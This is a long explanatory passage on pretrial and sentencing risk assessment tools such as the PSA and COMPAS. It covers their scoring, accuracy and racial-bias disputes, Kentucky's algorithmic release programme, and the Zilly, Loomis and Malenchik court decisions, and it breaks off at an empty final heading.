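# Risk assessment tools in court: decision-maker or advisor, and what training can and cannot fix

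## What is a court risk tool, and how does its score reach the judge?

A court risk tool is a formula or statistical model that estimates a defendant's chance of a stated outcome, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Court staff enter facts such as age and past convictions, and the tool returns a score, either a number or a band such as low, moderate or high. The score goes to a judge, often with a recommendation, and the judge makes the order. Such tools are common in the United States. The *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), from the project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), cites a 2019 survey in which close to two thirds of jurisdictions used one before trial, and nearly half had adopted one within the previous five years. The survey is now old, and *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) describes the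 two thirds more cautiously, as a share of the counties surveyed.

Judges see these scores at two points in a case. One is the first hearing after an arrest, when the judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms, such as a signed promise to return (a signature bond), regular check-ins, an ankle monitor or a cash payment. The law presumes the person innocent, so the decision is not meant to punish, and the judge mainly weighs the risk that the person will flee or commit a new crime. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the legal task as balancing those risks against the cost of locking someone up.

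At sentencing, after guilt is decided, the judge chooses between punishments such as prison and probation and sets their length and conditions. Risk is only one consideration. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), gives deterrence and retribution as examples of others, and a risk score measures neither. Someone who killed a spouse may be very unlikely to offend again and still deserve a long sentence. Even a perfect forecast would therefore settle much less at sentencing than at the bail hearing. Courts still use the tools at sentencing. *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), listed nine states where sentencing judges received the results.

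### Two tools

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool developed with funding from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, which cover age, the current charge and the person's record, and three outcomes, which are failure to appear (FTA), new criminal arrest (NCA) and new violent criminal arrest (NVCA). FTA means a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. NCA means any arrest during release, including one by citation, in which the person is not jailed. All three outcomes are events in official records. An NCA score estimates the chance that police will arrest someone, which is related to, but different from, the chance that the person will commit a crime.

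COMPAS is a commercial product from equivant, formerly Northpointe. It measures "needs" (drug use, unstable housing, criminal friends) as well as risk, and courts have used it before trial and at sentencing. ProPublica counted 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from records, and reported that the company would not disclose its calculations. Equivant objects to the way people use that number. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 journal article, it stated that the great majority of the 137 items are needs factors that play no part in the risk score.

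Northpointe's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that a COMPAS score ranks a person against a "norm group" of other offenders, in deciles from 1 to 10. Someone with a 4 is rated less risky than 60% of that group and more risky than 30% of it. Deciles 1 to 4 are the low band, 5 to 7 the moderate, and 8 to 10 the high. The agency that uses the software picks the norm group, so the same answers could produce a different decile at another agency.

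The two tools can rate the same person very differently. Angwin and colleagues opened their article with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and whose record was four juvenile misdemeanors. COMPAS gave her an 8. The PSA counts only adult history, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). If she had no charge pending, her only points on the PSA's scale for new arrests would have been 2 for her age, which makes a score of 2 out of 6.

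### From the arrest to the order

According to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, the PSA process starts after an arrest, when staff search local databases to see which of the tool's nine factors apply. Depending on the county, these staff work for the court, a pretrial agency or the probation department. Most of the work is clerical, but someone has to decide whether the current charge counts as violent.

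Staff enter the answers and software adds up the points. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and require each report to show the result for every factor along with three separate scores. The tool's developers set the weights and the cutoffs that turn raw points into a final score. Some places want words instead of numbers. Kentucky, for example, requires risk levels, so it uses a version that prints bands such as low, moderate and high, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

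The tool's scores are only predictions. The recommendation comes from a second instrument, the release matrix, a grid that turns a pair of scores into a level of supervision. It is called the Decision-Making Framework (DMF) in older PSA documents and the Release Conditions Matrix in newer ones. Each county or state writes its own. In Montana, the conditions reflect how members of an advisory committee have allocated pretrial resources, according to a footnote in the Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026). APPR's *Promoting Success* advises that a matrix should set presumptive release levels and never include detention.

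A staff member then writes the report, and may have a little discretion outside the formula. Under the matrix of Tuolumne County, California (2024), staff may raise a person by one level because of the circumstances of the offence, whatever the score. Monterey County keeps a blank report for the judge in the same packet as its copy of APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The form lists thirty conditions to choose from when recommending terms in case the court finds release appropriate, and has a signature line for a deputy probation officer or aide. The judge therefore receives a probation document that contains the scores.

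At the hearing, the judge has this report, the charges and the lawyers' arguments. Under Montana's guide, the judge is to set the least restrictive conditions consistent with the matrix, but may depart from it because of the defendant's circumstances or the case, for instance when the charge is serious or violent. For a few charges, such as repeat drunk driving or assault on a partner, the starting point is Level 2 even where the scores alone would give Level 1. The judge signs the order, and the report's influence on it can range from none to almost total.

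At sentencing, the score takes longer to reach the judge. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) describes the process. After conviction, department staff interview the defendant, complete COMPAS as part of the presentence investigation, and write up the results in a report with suggested conditions of supervision. The risk scales estimate the chance of an arrest for a felony, violent or non-violent, within three years. In a pilot in Kalamazoo County, staff added the needs results to almost 350 reports. The two judges involved wrote that the information had not altered their sentences but had helped them fit probation terms to the person. Their account provides little evidence of how a high risk score affects a prison term, because it concerns the needs scales and they were describing their own decisions to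 the department that ran the pilot.

### One defendant, with every number

This example uses an invented defendant in Boone County, Missouri. He is 21, and police have arrested him for stealing a laptop. He already has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction. He has never served a jail or prison sentence, and he missed one hearing last year. The points below are the PSA's published weights, and a dash means the factor is not used in that score.

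| PSA factor | His answer | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offence, and 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
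| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to appear, past 2 years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Failure to appear, older than 2 years | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4 of 7** | **7 of 13** | **2 of 7** |
| **Final score** | | **4 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **No flag** |

The conversion in the last row follows fixed tables. Three or four FTA points convert to a score of 4, and seven or eight NCA points convert to a 5. The violence scale gives only a yes or a no, and a defendant who reaches four points gets the "violence flag".

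Staff at Boone County Adult Court Services score the Public Safety Assessment before the bond hearing. The agency's *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts a failure-to-appear score of 4 and a new-criminal-activity score of 5 at Release Level 3, the highest of three. At that level, the man would get court date notifications, report to the agency immediately after leaving jail, and check in every week. The judge could add conditions, including money bail, or order something else instead.

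Small changes in the facts would change his level. If he were 23, he would lose the two points for age, his NCA score would fall to 4, and the matrix would put him at Level 2, with check-ins at least twice a month. The pending charge adds more to his NCA total than any other item, although he has not been convicted of it. If a prosecutor had dropped it the week before, his NCA score would be 3 and he would also be at Level 2.

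The recommendation for him also depends on the jurisdiction. In Montana, a 4 and a 5 lead to Level 2 of three, with a check-in at least once a month. In Tuolumne County, they lead to Level 3 of four, also with monthly check-ins. Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of a randomised trial of the PSA, used a matrix that has since changed. Ben-Michael and colleagues simplify it to one rule, which recommends a signature bond if both scores are below 5 and cash bail otherwise. He would have received a cash bail recommendation there, but with one fewer NCA point his 5 would have been a 4 and the recommendation a signature bond. The forecast was identical in all four places, and local policy determined the recommendation that followed from it.

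The same score also means different things in different places. For an NCA score of 5, the matrix in Boone County, Missouri, lists a 74% chance of staying arrest-free. Montana lists 57%, based on its own cases closed between 2023 and 2025. Until it has local data, Tuolumne County uses 55%, a figure from the sites where researchers developed and validated the PSA. So about 26 in 100 people with a 5 are arrested again in Boone County, compared with 43 in Montana. Differences in policing, the length of cases and whom judges release presumably account for much of the gap. A judge who moved from Montana to Boone County and interpreted a 5 the same way would greatly overestimate the risk of a new arrest.

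### Points tables and machine learning

Most of these tools only loosely qualify as artificial intelligence, though people often call them that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most tools in use worldwide rely on older actuarial statistics. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS is harder to judge because the company documents so little, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

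In machine learning proper, software fits many versions of a model to past cases and keeps the one with the smallest error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one such system in use in this field, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, which is not a court. It was a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their results. Their search was not exhaustive, so others may exist. Still, the scarcity makes sense, because machine learning helps most with rich data such as images or text, whereas a court tool has a handful of inputs like age, criminal record and pending charges. Tests on crime data have also shown no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

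A good deal of the argument about courts and algorithms depends on the kind of tool involved. A defence lawyer can check a PSA score by hand. COMPAS is opaque because a company keeps its formula private, so disclosure would largely solve the problem, whereas a random forest would remain hard to explain even if all its code were public. A judge can also learn all of the PSA's arithmetic in about an hour, which nobody could promise for a random forest. Research comparing judges with algorithms often uses a model that no court uses. For a 2018 comparison, Kleinberg and colleagues trained their own model using gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its performance is evidence of what software could do with court records, but not direct evidence about a nine-factor points table like the PSA's.

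### How accurate are the scores?

Suppose that judges release 100 people and police arrest 30 of them again. A tool had rated 40 of the 100 as high risk, and 20 of those 40 were arrested again. The other 20 are false positives, people rated high risk who were not arrested again. They are 20 of the 70 people with no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 29%. The tool did not rate the remaining 10 of the 30 rearrested people as high risk. They are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 33%. A higher cutoff for "high" would lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate. The choice of cutoff depends on how bad one thinks it is to hold a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call that a normative choice.

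A tool is well calibrated if its estimated percentages match the actual rates. For example, among people with an estimated 10% chance of a new arrest, about 10 in 100 are arrested again.

Validation studies quote the AUC, or area under the curve, more often than any other figure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two people with new arrests scored 5 and 3, and three people without scored 4, 3 and 2, there are six pairs to compare. The person who scored 5 is higher in all three of their pairs. The person with a new arrest who scored 3 is higher in one pair, tied in one and lower in one. The total is 4.5 out of 6, which gives an AUC of 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

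Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary. This means that if one released defendant will fail and another won't, the tool gives the higher risk score to the one who will fail roughly 64 to 73 times in 100. In the same summary, AUCs for sentencing tools range from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

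Desmarais and colleagues call the validity they found "good to excellent". Northpointe has cited a stricter rule of thumb, under which 0.70 and above is satisfactory and anything from 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate. By that rule, COMPAS was below satisfactory in Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported 66.4% on a closely related measure with the ten deciles, and 63.6% with only the three bands, which carry less information. These tools rank people better than chance but put many pairs of people in the wrong order. The evidence is also thin, with 11 studies up to the end of 2018, and such studies can observe conduct on release only for people a judge released.

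AUC does not measure calibration. A tool that doubled everyone's estimated risk would rank them in the same order and have the same AUC. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that few validation studies report calibration. It matters in court because a judge sees one person at a time, not a pair to compare. One exception is a New York study in which DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, checked COMPAS on probation cases. Actual rearrest rates were close to the expected ones, at 16.9% in the low band, 32.7% in the medium and 53.8% in the high, and the AUC was 0.71. Even so, a judge who took "high risk" to mean "will reoffend" would be wrong about nearly half the people in the high band, who had no new arrest.

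The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2016, over COMPAS and race. ProPublica followed 7,214 people in Broward County for two years and treated any score above the low band as a prediction of reoffending. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.85% of black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants had such a score; among those who did, 27.99% of black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants had a low one. Northpointe replied that a higher score was equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, since 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both claims can be true with an equation: FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the group's base rate of reoffending,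 and PPV is the share of high scorers who reoffend. Base rates in the data were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants. If both groups have a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35%, the false positive rate is 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a data error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. As long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a county that wants equal error rates has to accept that "high risk" will mean a different probability of reoffending for black and white defendants.

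## What separates advice from a decision?

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, defines an automated decision-making system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". That covers both a program that gives a judge a number and one that releases people from jail without a judge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright (2025) finds the definition vague and instead sets out four arrangements, all of which courts have used, ordered from least to most reliant on the tool.

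| Arrangement | What the judge receives | Court example |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | The case file and the lawyers' arguments | Sentencing in Broward County, Florida, as of 2016 |
| Score only | A prediction, with no advice on what to do | Kentucky bail decisions before June 2011 |
| Score with recommendation | A prediction and a suggested order | Kentucky bail decisions from June 2011 |
| Rule that dictates the outcome | Nothing, because court staff release the person first | Kentucky's Administrative Release programme |

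Before June 2011, a Kentucky pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of each booking, described the arrest, and could mention whether a checklist rated the person low, moderate or high risk. The judge set bail within a few minutes. A state law effective 8 June 2011 kept the checklist but changed the call in two ways. The officer now had to report the risk level, and for anyone at low or moderate risk, the judge also heard a recommendation to release the person without requiring money. The law included no recommendation for people at high risk.

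A risk tool's official role can differ from how a judge uses it. Broward County gives its judges COMPAS scores at bail hearings. Judge John Hurley told Angwin and colleagues that the scores had helped him when he was new to the job. But he had not relied on them for a couple of years, so the defendants in front of him were in almost the same position as if the court had no tool.

### Release without a judge in Kentucky

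Kentucky releases some people almost entirely by formula. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, describes the state's Administrative Release program, which it began phasing in in 2013. A person had to meet three conditions. The arrest had to be an ordinary one, which ruled out bench warrants, for example. Every charge had to be on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance. The person's combined PSA score had to be below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. Staff released people who met all three conditions "on recognizance", meaning on a promise to return with no money at stake. About 21% of cases qualified.

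From November 2015, individual judges could choose whether to allow these releases, and in January 2017 the programme became mandatory statewide, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*. It still runs, under the name Pre-Arraignment Release, and now includes certain Class D felonies, the state's lowest felony class, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page.

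Before the programme, judges released only 19.8% of eligible people on recognizance. Most of the others had to pay money up front or would owe it if they missed court or broke the law. Albright estimates that the programme raised the share released on recognizance by 50.5 percentage points and cut the eligible group's hours in detention by about 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the effect on new arrests was small and statistically insignificant. The true rise in releases was probably larger than estimated, because court data do not identify every eligible case correctly.

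Still, "released by algorithm" overstates the score's role. Only 34% of cases had eligible charges, while 75% had a low enough score, so the charge list excluded far more people than the tool did. The rule also cannot order anyone to stay in jail; it can only release people. The young man accused of taking a laptop in Boone County, with PSA scores of 4 and 5, would presumably have a combined 9 in Kentucky, so staff would call a judge. According to Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (2026), that judge would get his scores, a recommendation, the police citation and his record, and could still release him.

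### Why a recommendation is not a prediction

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and later events can show whether it was accurate. A recommendation, which Albright calls a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", adds a view about how much risk is acceptable. A decision is the order that the jail and the defendant must then obey.

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of a new arrest before trial. Let D be the harm of jailing him until then, and M the harm of whatever he would be arrested for. Releasing him has an expected harm of 0.2 × M, so detention does less harm only if 0.2 × M is greater than D, which means the 20% risk must exceed a threshold of D/M. A county that considers the new offence ten times as bad as the jailing has a threshold of 10% and detains him. Another county that accepts the same forecast but considers the offence only three times as bad has a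 threshold of 33% and releases him.

This simplification assumes that jail prevents the offence, and it ignores legal limits on detention. Albright's model of a bail judge uses a similar comparison, but the harms it compares are to the judge's reputation.

Even if a tool ranked defendants perfectly by risk, the court would still have to choose how far down the list to release people. Albright contrasts bail with housing for homeless people, where officials have a set number of homes and can work down a ranked list until none are left. A bail court has no set number of releases.

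Kentucky's 2011 law shows how much depends on that choice. The checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, and the high band began at 14. The state recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had been granting such release in 32% of cases. Without changing any defendant's score, the state could have matched what judges were already doing by drawing the line at 4, according to Albright, while a line at 2 would have implied that it wanted fewer of these releases.

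### Five tests of who decides

People who disagree about whether the judge or the tool decides are often asking different questions. The easiest one to answer is who signs the order. The signature matters legally because it establishes whose order a defendant can challenge. But it shows little about how the order came about, since a judge who approves every probation report unread signs the same form as one who checks each line.

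Who may depart from the recommendation, and what happens when they do, is a better guide to a judge's freedom. In Kentucky after 2011, a judge who departed from it formally had only to give a reason, and a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The political consequences can be much more serious. Albright describes calls to remove a Milwaukee district attorney over a low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. People were angry partly because the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment.

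One can also ask whether the order would have been different without the tool. Nobody can rerun a hearing, so researchers compare groups. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people online to estimate defendants' risk, showed the tool's estimate to only some of them, and measured its influence as:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

The tool's influence can be measured as (t − c) / (r − c), where t is the average estimate from people who saw the tool's figure, c is the average from people who did not, and r is the figure itself. If people without the tool estimate 30%, the tool's figure is 50% and people with the tool estimate 40%, the influence is 0.5. A value of 0 means that people ignored the tool, and 1 means that they adopted its figure. Counting how often judge and tool agree would not measure this, because both may favour releasing a first-time shoplifter whom the judge would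 have released anyway.

A legislature or committee often set the threshold years before the arrest. Neither the defendant nor the judge can easily challenge it at a hearing that lasts a few minutes.

Finally, Albright argues that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a mistake from the judge to whoever designed the recommendation. She cites a report that after changes to the bail laws, New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

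The answers can change even when the defendant and the result stay the same. Suppose Kentucky releases a low-risk shoplifter without money bail twice, in 2012 after a call to a judge and in 2017 through Administrative Release.

| Test | Call to a judge, 2012 | Administrative Release, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order? | The judge | Court staff |
| Who may depart, and at what cost? | The judge, by giving a brief reason | Apparently nobody, if the person qualifies |
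| Would the order have differed? | In some cases | In most cases, compared with leaving it to a judge |
| Who set the threshold? | The legislature | The state Supreme Court |
| Who answers for a mistake? | The judge, with some cover from the legislature | Mainly the court that wrote the rule |

### The sentence of Paul Zilly

On 15 February 2013, Paul Zilly came before Judge James Babler in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. According to Angwin and colleagues, the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail with supervision afterwards, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal. But Babler had also seen Zilly's COMPAS results, which rated him at high risk of future violent crime and medium risk of general reoffending. He said in court that the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", although one of the two ratings was only medium. He rejected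 the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

A public defender appealed and called as a witness Tim Brennan, who had co-founded Northpointe and helped create COMPAS. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and had originally wanted to stay away from the courts, though he had softened on that over time. He disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. After this testimony, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. At a hearing on 14 November 2013, he said that without COMPAS he would probably have given "one year, six months".

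By the judge's own account, the score added six months to the sentence. But he estimated that he would have given 18 months without it, six months more than the prosecutor had recommended, so it seems he would have rejected the deal anyway. Angwin and colleagues present the case as almost exactly what a lawyer for Wisconsin had said should not happen, a judge giving the maximum sentence because of a high score. The facts they report are less extreme, because they do not show that two years was the maximum, and the score seems to account for a quarter of the original term. Six more months in prison is still a serious consequence of a rating that its designer had not meant for sentencing.

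Babler's estimate also deserves some caution. He gave it nine months after the original sentence, having heard the developer criticise this use of the tool, and it exactly matched the term he had just settled on. He may have been remembering his earlier view of the case or justifying the new sentence.

Most of the tests suggest that Babler was the decision-maker. He made the order, and he was free to disregard the scores. Angwin and colleagues mention no recommended prison term attached to them, so he had none to depart from. Wisconsin judges were supposed to use COMPAS mainly to find people suited to probation or treatment, not to lengthen sentences. The company had set the cutoff for "high", but Babler decided that a high score called for more prison time. When the sentence was challenged, he had to reconsider it. Only one test, whether the order would have been different without the scores,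 suggests that the tool decided, and that test mattered most to Zilly.

### Three views of who decides

Christine Remington, an assistant attorney general, defended the view that the tool is an advisor when she represented Wisconsin in *State v. Loomis*, a later challenge to the use of COMPAS at sentencing. The state argued that judges may consider a score alongside other factors, and Remington said the score alone should not determine a sentence. Officials in Kentucky hold a similar view, and Darcy describes the PSA as a tool to assist judges.

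There is a good case for this view. Judges often do what a prosecutor, defence lawyer or probation officer suggests, yet nobody concludes that the adviser sentenced the defendant. A judge can also consider things a formula misses, such as the religious conversion and efforts to quit drugs that Zilly said his score ignored. Because a named person makes the order, the defendant has someone to persuade, and Zilly's lawyer did persuade Babler to shorten the sentence. Hurley disregarded COMPAS in Broward County, which shows that some judges do use their freedom to depart from a score. But all of this depends on judges being able to recognise a bad score, and the right to depart from it does not give them that ability.

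Critics reply that a tool in effect makes the decision when judges rarely depart from it or cannot examine it. Angwin and colleagues come close to saying this about Zilly, and they report that defendants rarely get to challenge their assessments. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told them that courts should not allow risk assessments unless both sides can see all the data behind them. A judge who has a few minutes per case and cannot see the formula behind a score has very little basis for disagreeing with it.

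Psychological research strengthens this argument. Green and Chen summarise research on automation bias, the tendency to overlook a system's errors and follow its advice without considering evidence against it. Earlier work also describes a "moral buffer", in which people feel less responsible for an outcome because the machine seems to be in charge. In Green and Chen's own experiment, with 554 online participants, people's opinions of the tool's accuracy had no association with its actual accuracy.

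Those participants were not judges, however, and they did not simply defer to the tool. Their estimates were less accurate than the tool's even when they could see its figure, so they often moved away from it and did worse. Green and Chen still describe judges as the final arbiters. Rare departures from a tool's recommendations would not prove the critics' case either, because a judge may independently agree with most of them. The argument is most convincing where judges change their orders after seeing a score and have no practical way to check it.

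On the third view, the real decision-makers are the officials who set the thresholds and write the release matrix. Albright provides much of the support for this view, though she doesn't fully endorse it and says that judges usually make the final decisions. She describes Kentucky's cutoff of 14 as a normative decision by the state, and uses Cowgill and Stevenson's phrase "algorithmic social engineering" for recommendations that reflect the designer's own policy preferences. Unlike a judge, who decides one case at a time, the officials who set a cutoff affect thousands of people they never meet.

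Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release* reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kentucky's Supreme Court ordered staff to extend release without a judge to all non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors and Class D felonies, unless the person posed a high risk of new criminal activity. People who would have needed a judge's approval a few months earlier could now go home without it because the court had changed the rule, not because their risk had been forecast differently.

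It is hard to deny that the officials decide releases like these. They have less control when a judge hears a recommendation and can reject it with a few words, because the officials have then chosen only the judge's starting point. The view that officials decide fits Zilly's case worst, because no official had tied his score to a prison term and the judge made that connection himself.

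## What does the law allow the tool to decide?

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided on 13 July 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence. The ruling made the tool only an advisor under state law. The court also listed permitted and prohibited uses of a score, and required written warnings in every report that contains one.

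Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. The presentence report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history on supervision, and the results of the risk tools. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five on supervision.

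Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, for three reasons. He could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept the formula secret. The score described a group, although he had a right to a sentence based on his own case. COMPAS also took his sex into account.

The court agreed that Northpointe did not disclose how it weighed its factors. But Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any that were wrong. Seeing the answers helps a defendant whose arrest count is wrong, but it does little for one who accepts every entry and suspects that the formula gives one of them far too much weight.

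The court accepted that letting a score based on group data determine the sentence would raise due process problems. It cited an example from Wisconsin's corrections department: a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision scores medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

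The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed the software counted it as a risk factor, while the state said the software only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on sex. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether using sex this way violated equal protection.

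### What a Wisconsin judge may do with a score

| Question before the judge | May the COMPAS risk score count? |
|---|---|
| Should a low-risk person bound for prison get an alternative? | Yes, as one factor |
| Can this person live safely in the community under supervision? | Yes, but it may not be the determinative factor |
| What should the terms of probation or supervision be? | Yes |
| Should this person go to prison? | It may not determine the answer |
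| How severe should the sentence be? | It may not determine the answer |

These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who decides that someone cannot live safely in the community will normally send that person to prison, so a score that affects the decision about supervision also affects the decision about prison. This happened to Loomis when Horne ruled out probation and sentenced him to prison. The rule on alternatives to prison has a similar effect. If two people commit the same crime and only the one with the low score gets the alternative, the other goes to prison at least partly because of a score.

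Chief Justice Roggensack tried to make the line clearer in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with everything else, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction works when the other evidence strongly favors one sentence. But if the crime and the record leave a judge evenly divided between probation and prison, any further factor she considers, however lightly, will decide the case.

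The court also required every presentence report containing a COMPAS score to list these limits and to warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
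- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the developers intended it for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted this list of warnings updated as new research appeared. A judge who reads them learns that a defendant's score may be wrong, but not by how much or whether it is too high or too low. Experiments can test whether the warnings change any sentences.

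### Could an appeal court catch a breach?

In Wisconsin, a defendant who says a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The main evidence is what the judge said. Horne had named the risk tools in court as a reason for refusing probation, but at a later hearing he said he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

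The result may still have been right. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the method would fail in harder cases. For example, two judges might each send the same man, who has a long record and a high score, to prison. One decided on prison before she saw the score, and the other was leaning towards probation until he saw it. Both explain in court that the crime was serious and that the man has failed on supervision before. Only the second judge let the score determine the outcome, but the transcripts that an appeal court reads would be nearly identical.

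A judge will also nearly always have another reason to cite. The court noted that COMPAS risk scores rest largely on criminal history, so a high score usually comes with a record that supports a harsher sentence on its own. The rule requires factors that "independently support" the sentence, but the main independent factor will often be the same record that produced the score.

An appeal court could catch a judge who cites nothing except the score, or one who admits that it made the difference. Judge Babler came close to admitting this when he said that Paul Zilly's sentence would probably have been shorter without COMPAS. Under *Loomis*, that remark would have been strong grounds for appeal, but a judge who relied on the score without saying so would have been harder to catch. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow the ruling even if they tried. He said in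 Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will make the minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

Justice Abrahamson wanted a stricter rule, under which judges would have to discuss in court the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. This rule would give appeal courts more to review and expose judges who did not understand the tool, though judges could learn a standard paragraph and recite it. She pointed out that her own court had struggled to understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

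The ban on determinative scores can guide a conscientious judge, but appeal courts have little means of enforcing it.

### Indiana

Indiana's courts had faced the same problem six years earlier. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the defendant had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41, in the high band, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire on risk and needs that a probation officer completes. The trial judge mentioned the result twice and sentenced him to six years, two suspended.

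The Indiana Supreme Court ruled that an LSI-R score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that judges may not use it to set the "gross length" of a sentence. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of *J.S. v. State* (2010), a man convicted of child molesting argued that his judge should have treated his fairly low score as a reason for leniency. The court took up his case alongside Malenchik's, and his argument fails under its rule because a low score is not a mitigating circumstance.

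Indiana's judges may still use a score to decide how someone serves a sentence, including whether to suspend part of it. If a judge suspended two years of a six-year term instead of three because of a high score, the total sentence would still be six years, but the defendant would face an extra year in prison, before any credit for good behaviour. The court was also more enthusiastic about these tools than Wisconsin's court, and said that judges should consider the scores if possible.

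The ruling also shows that an appeals court may have little evidence of how a judge used the scores. The transcript of Malenchik's sentencing lacked punctuation, so the Indiana Supreme Court could not tell whether the judge had called the risk of reoffending high "according to" the tools or had begun a new sentence with those words. Because the judge had given plenty of other reasons, the court still concluded that he had not treated the scores as an independent aggravating factor.

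### Who has to show that a tool works?

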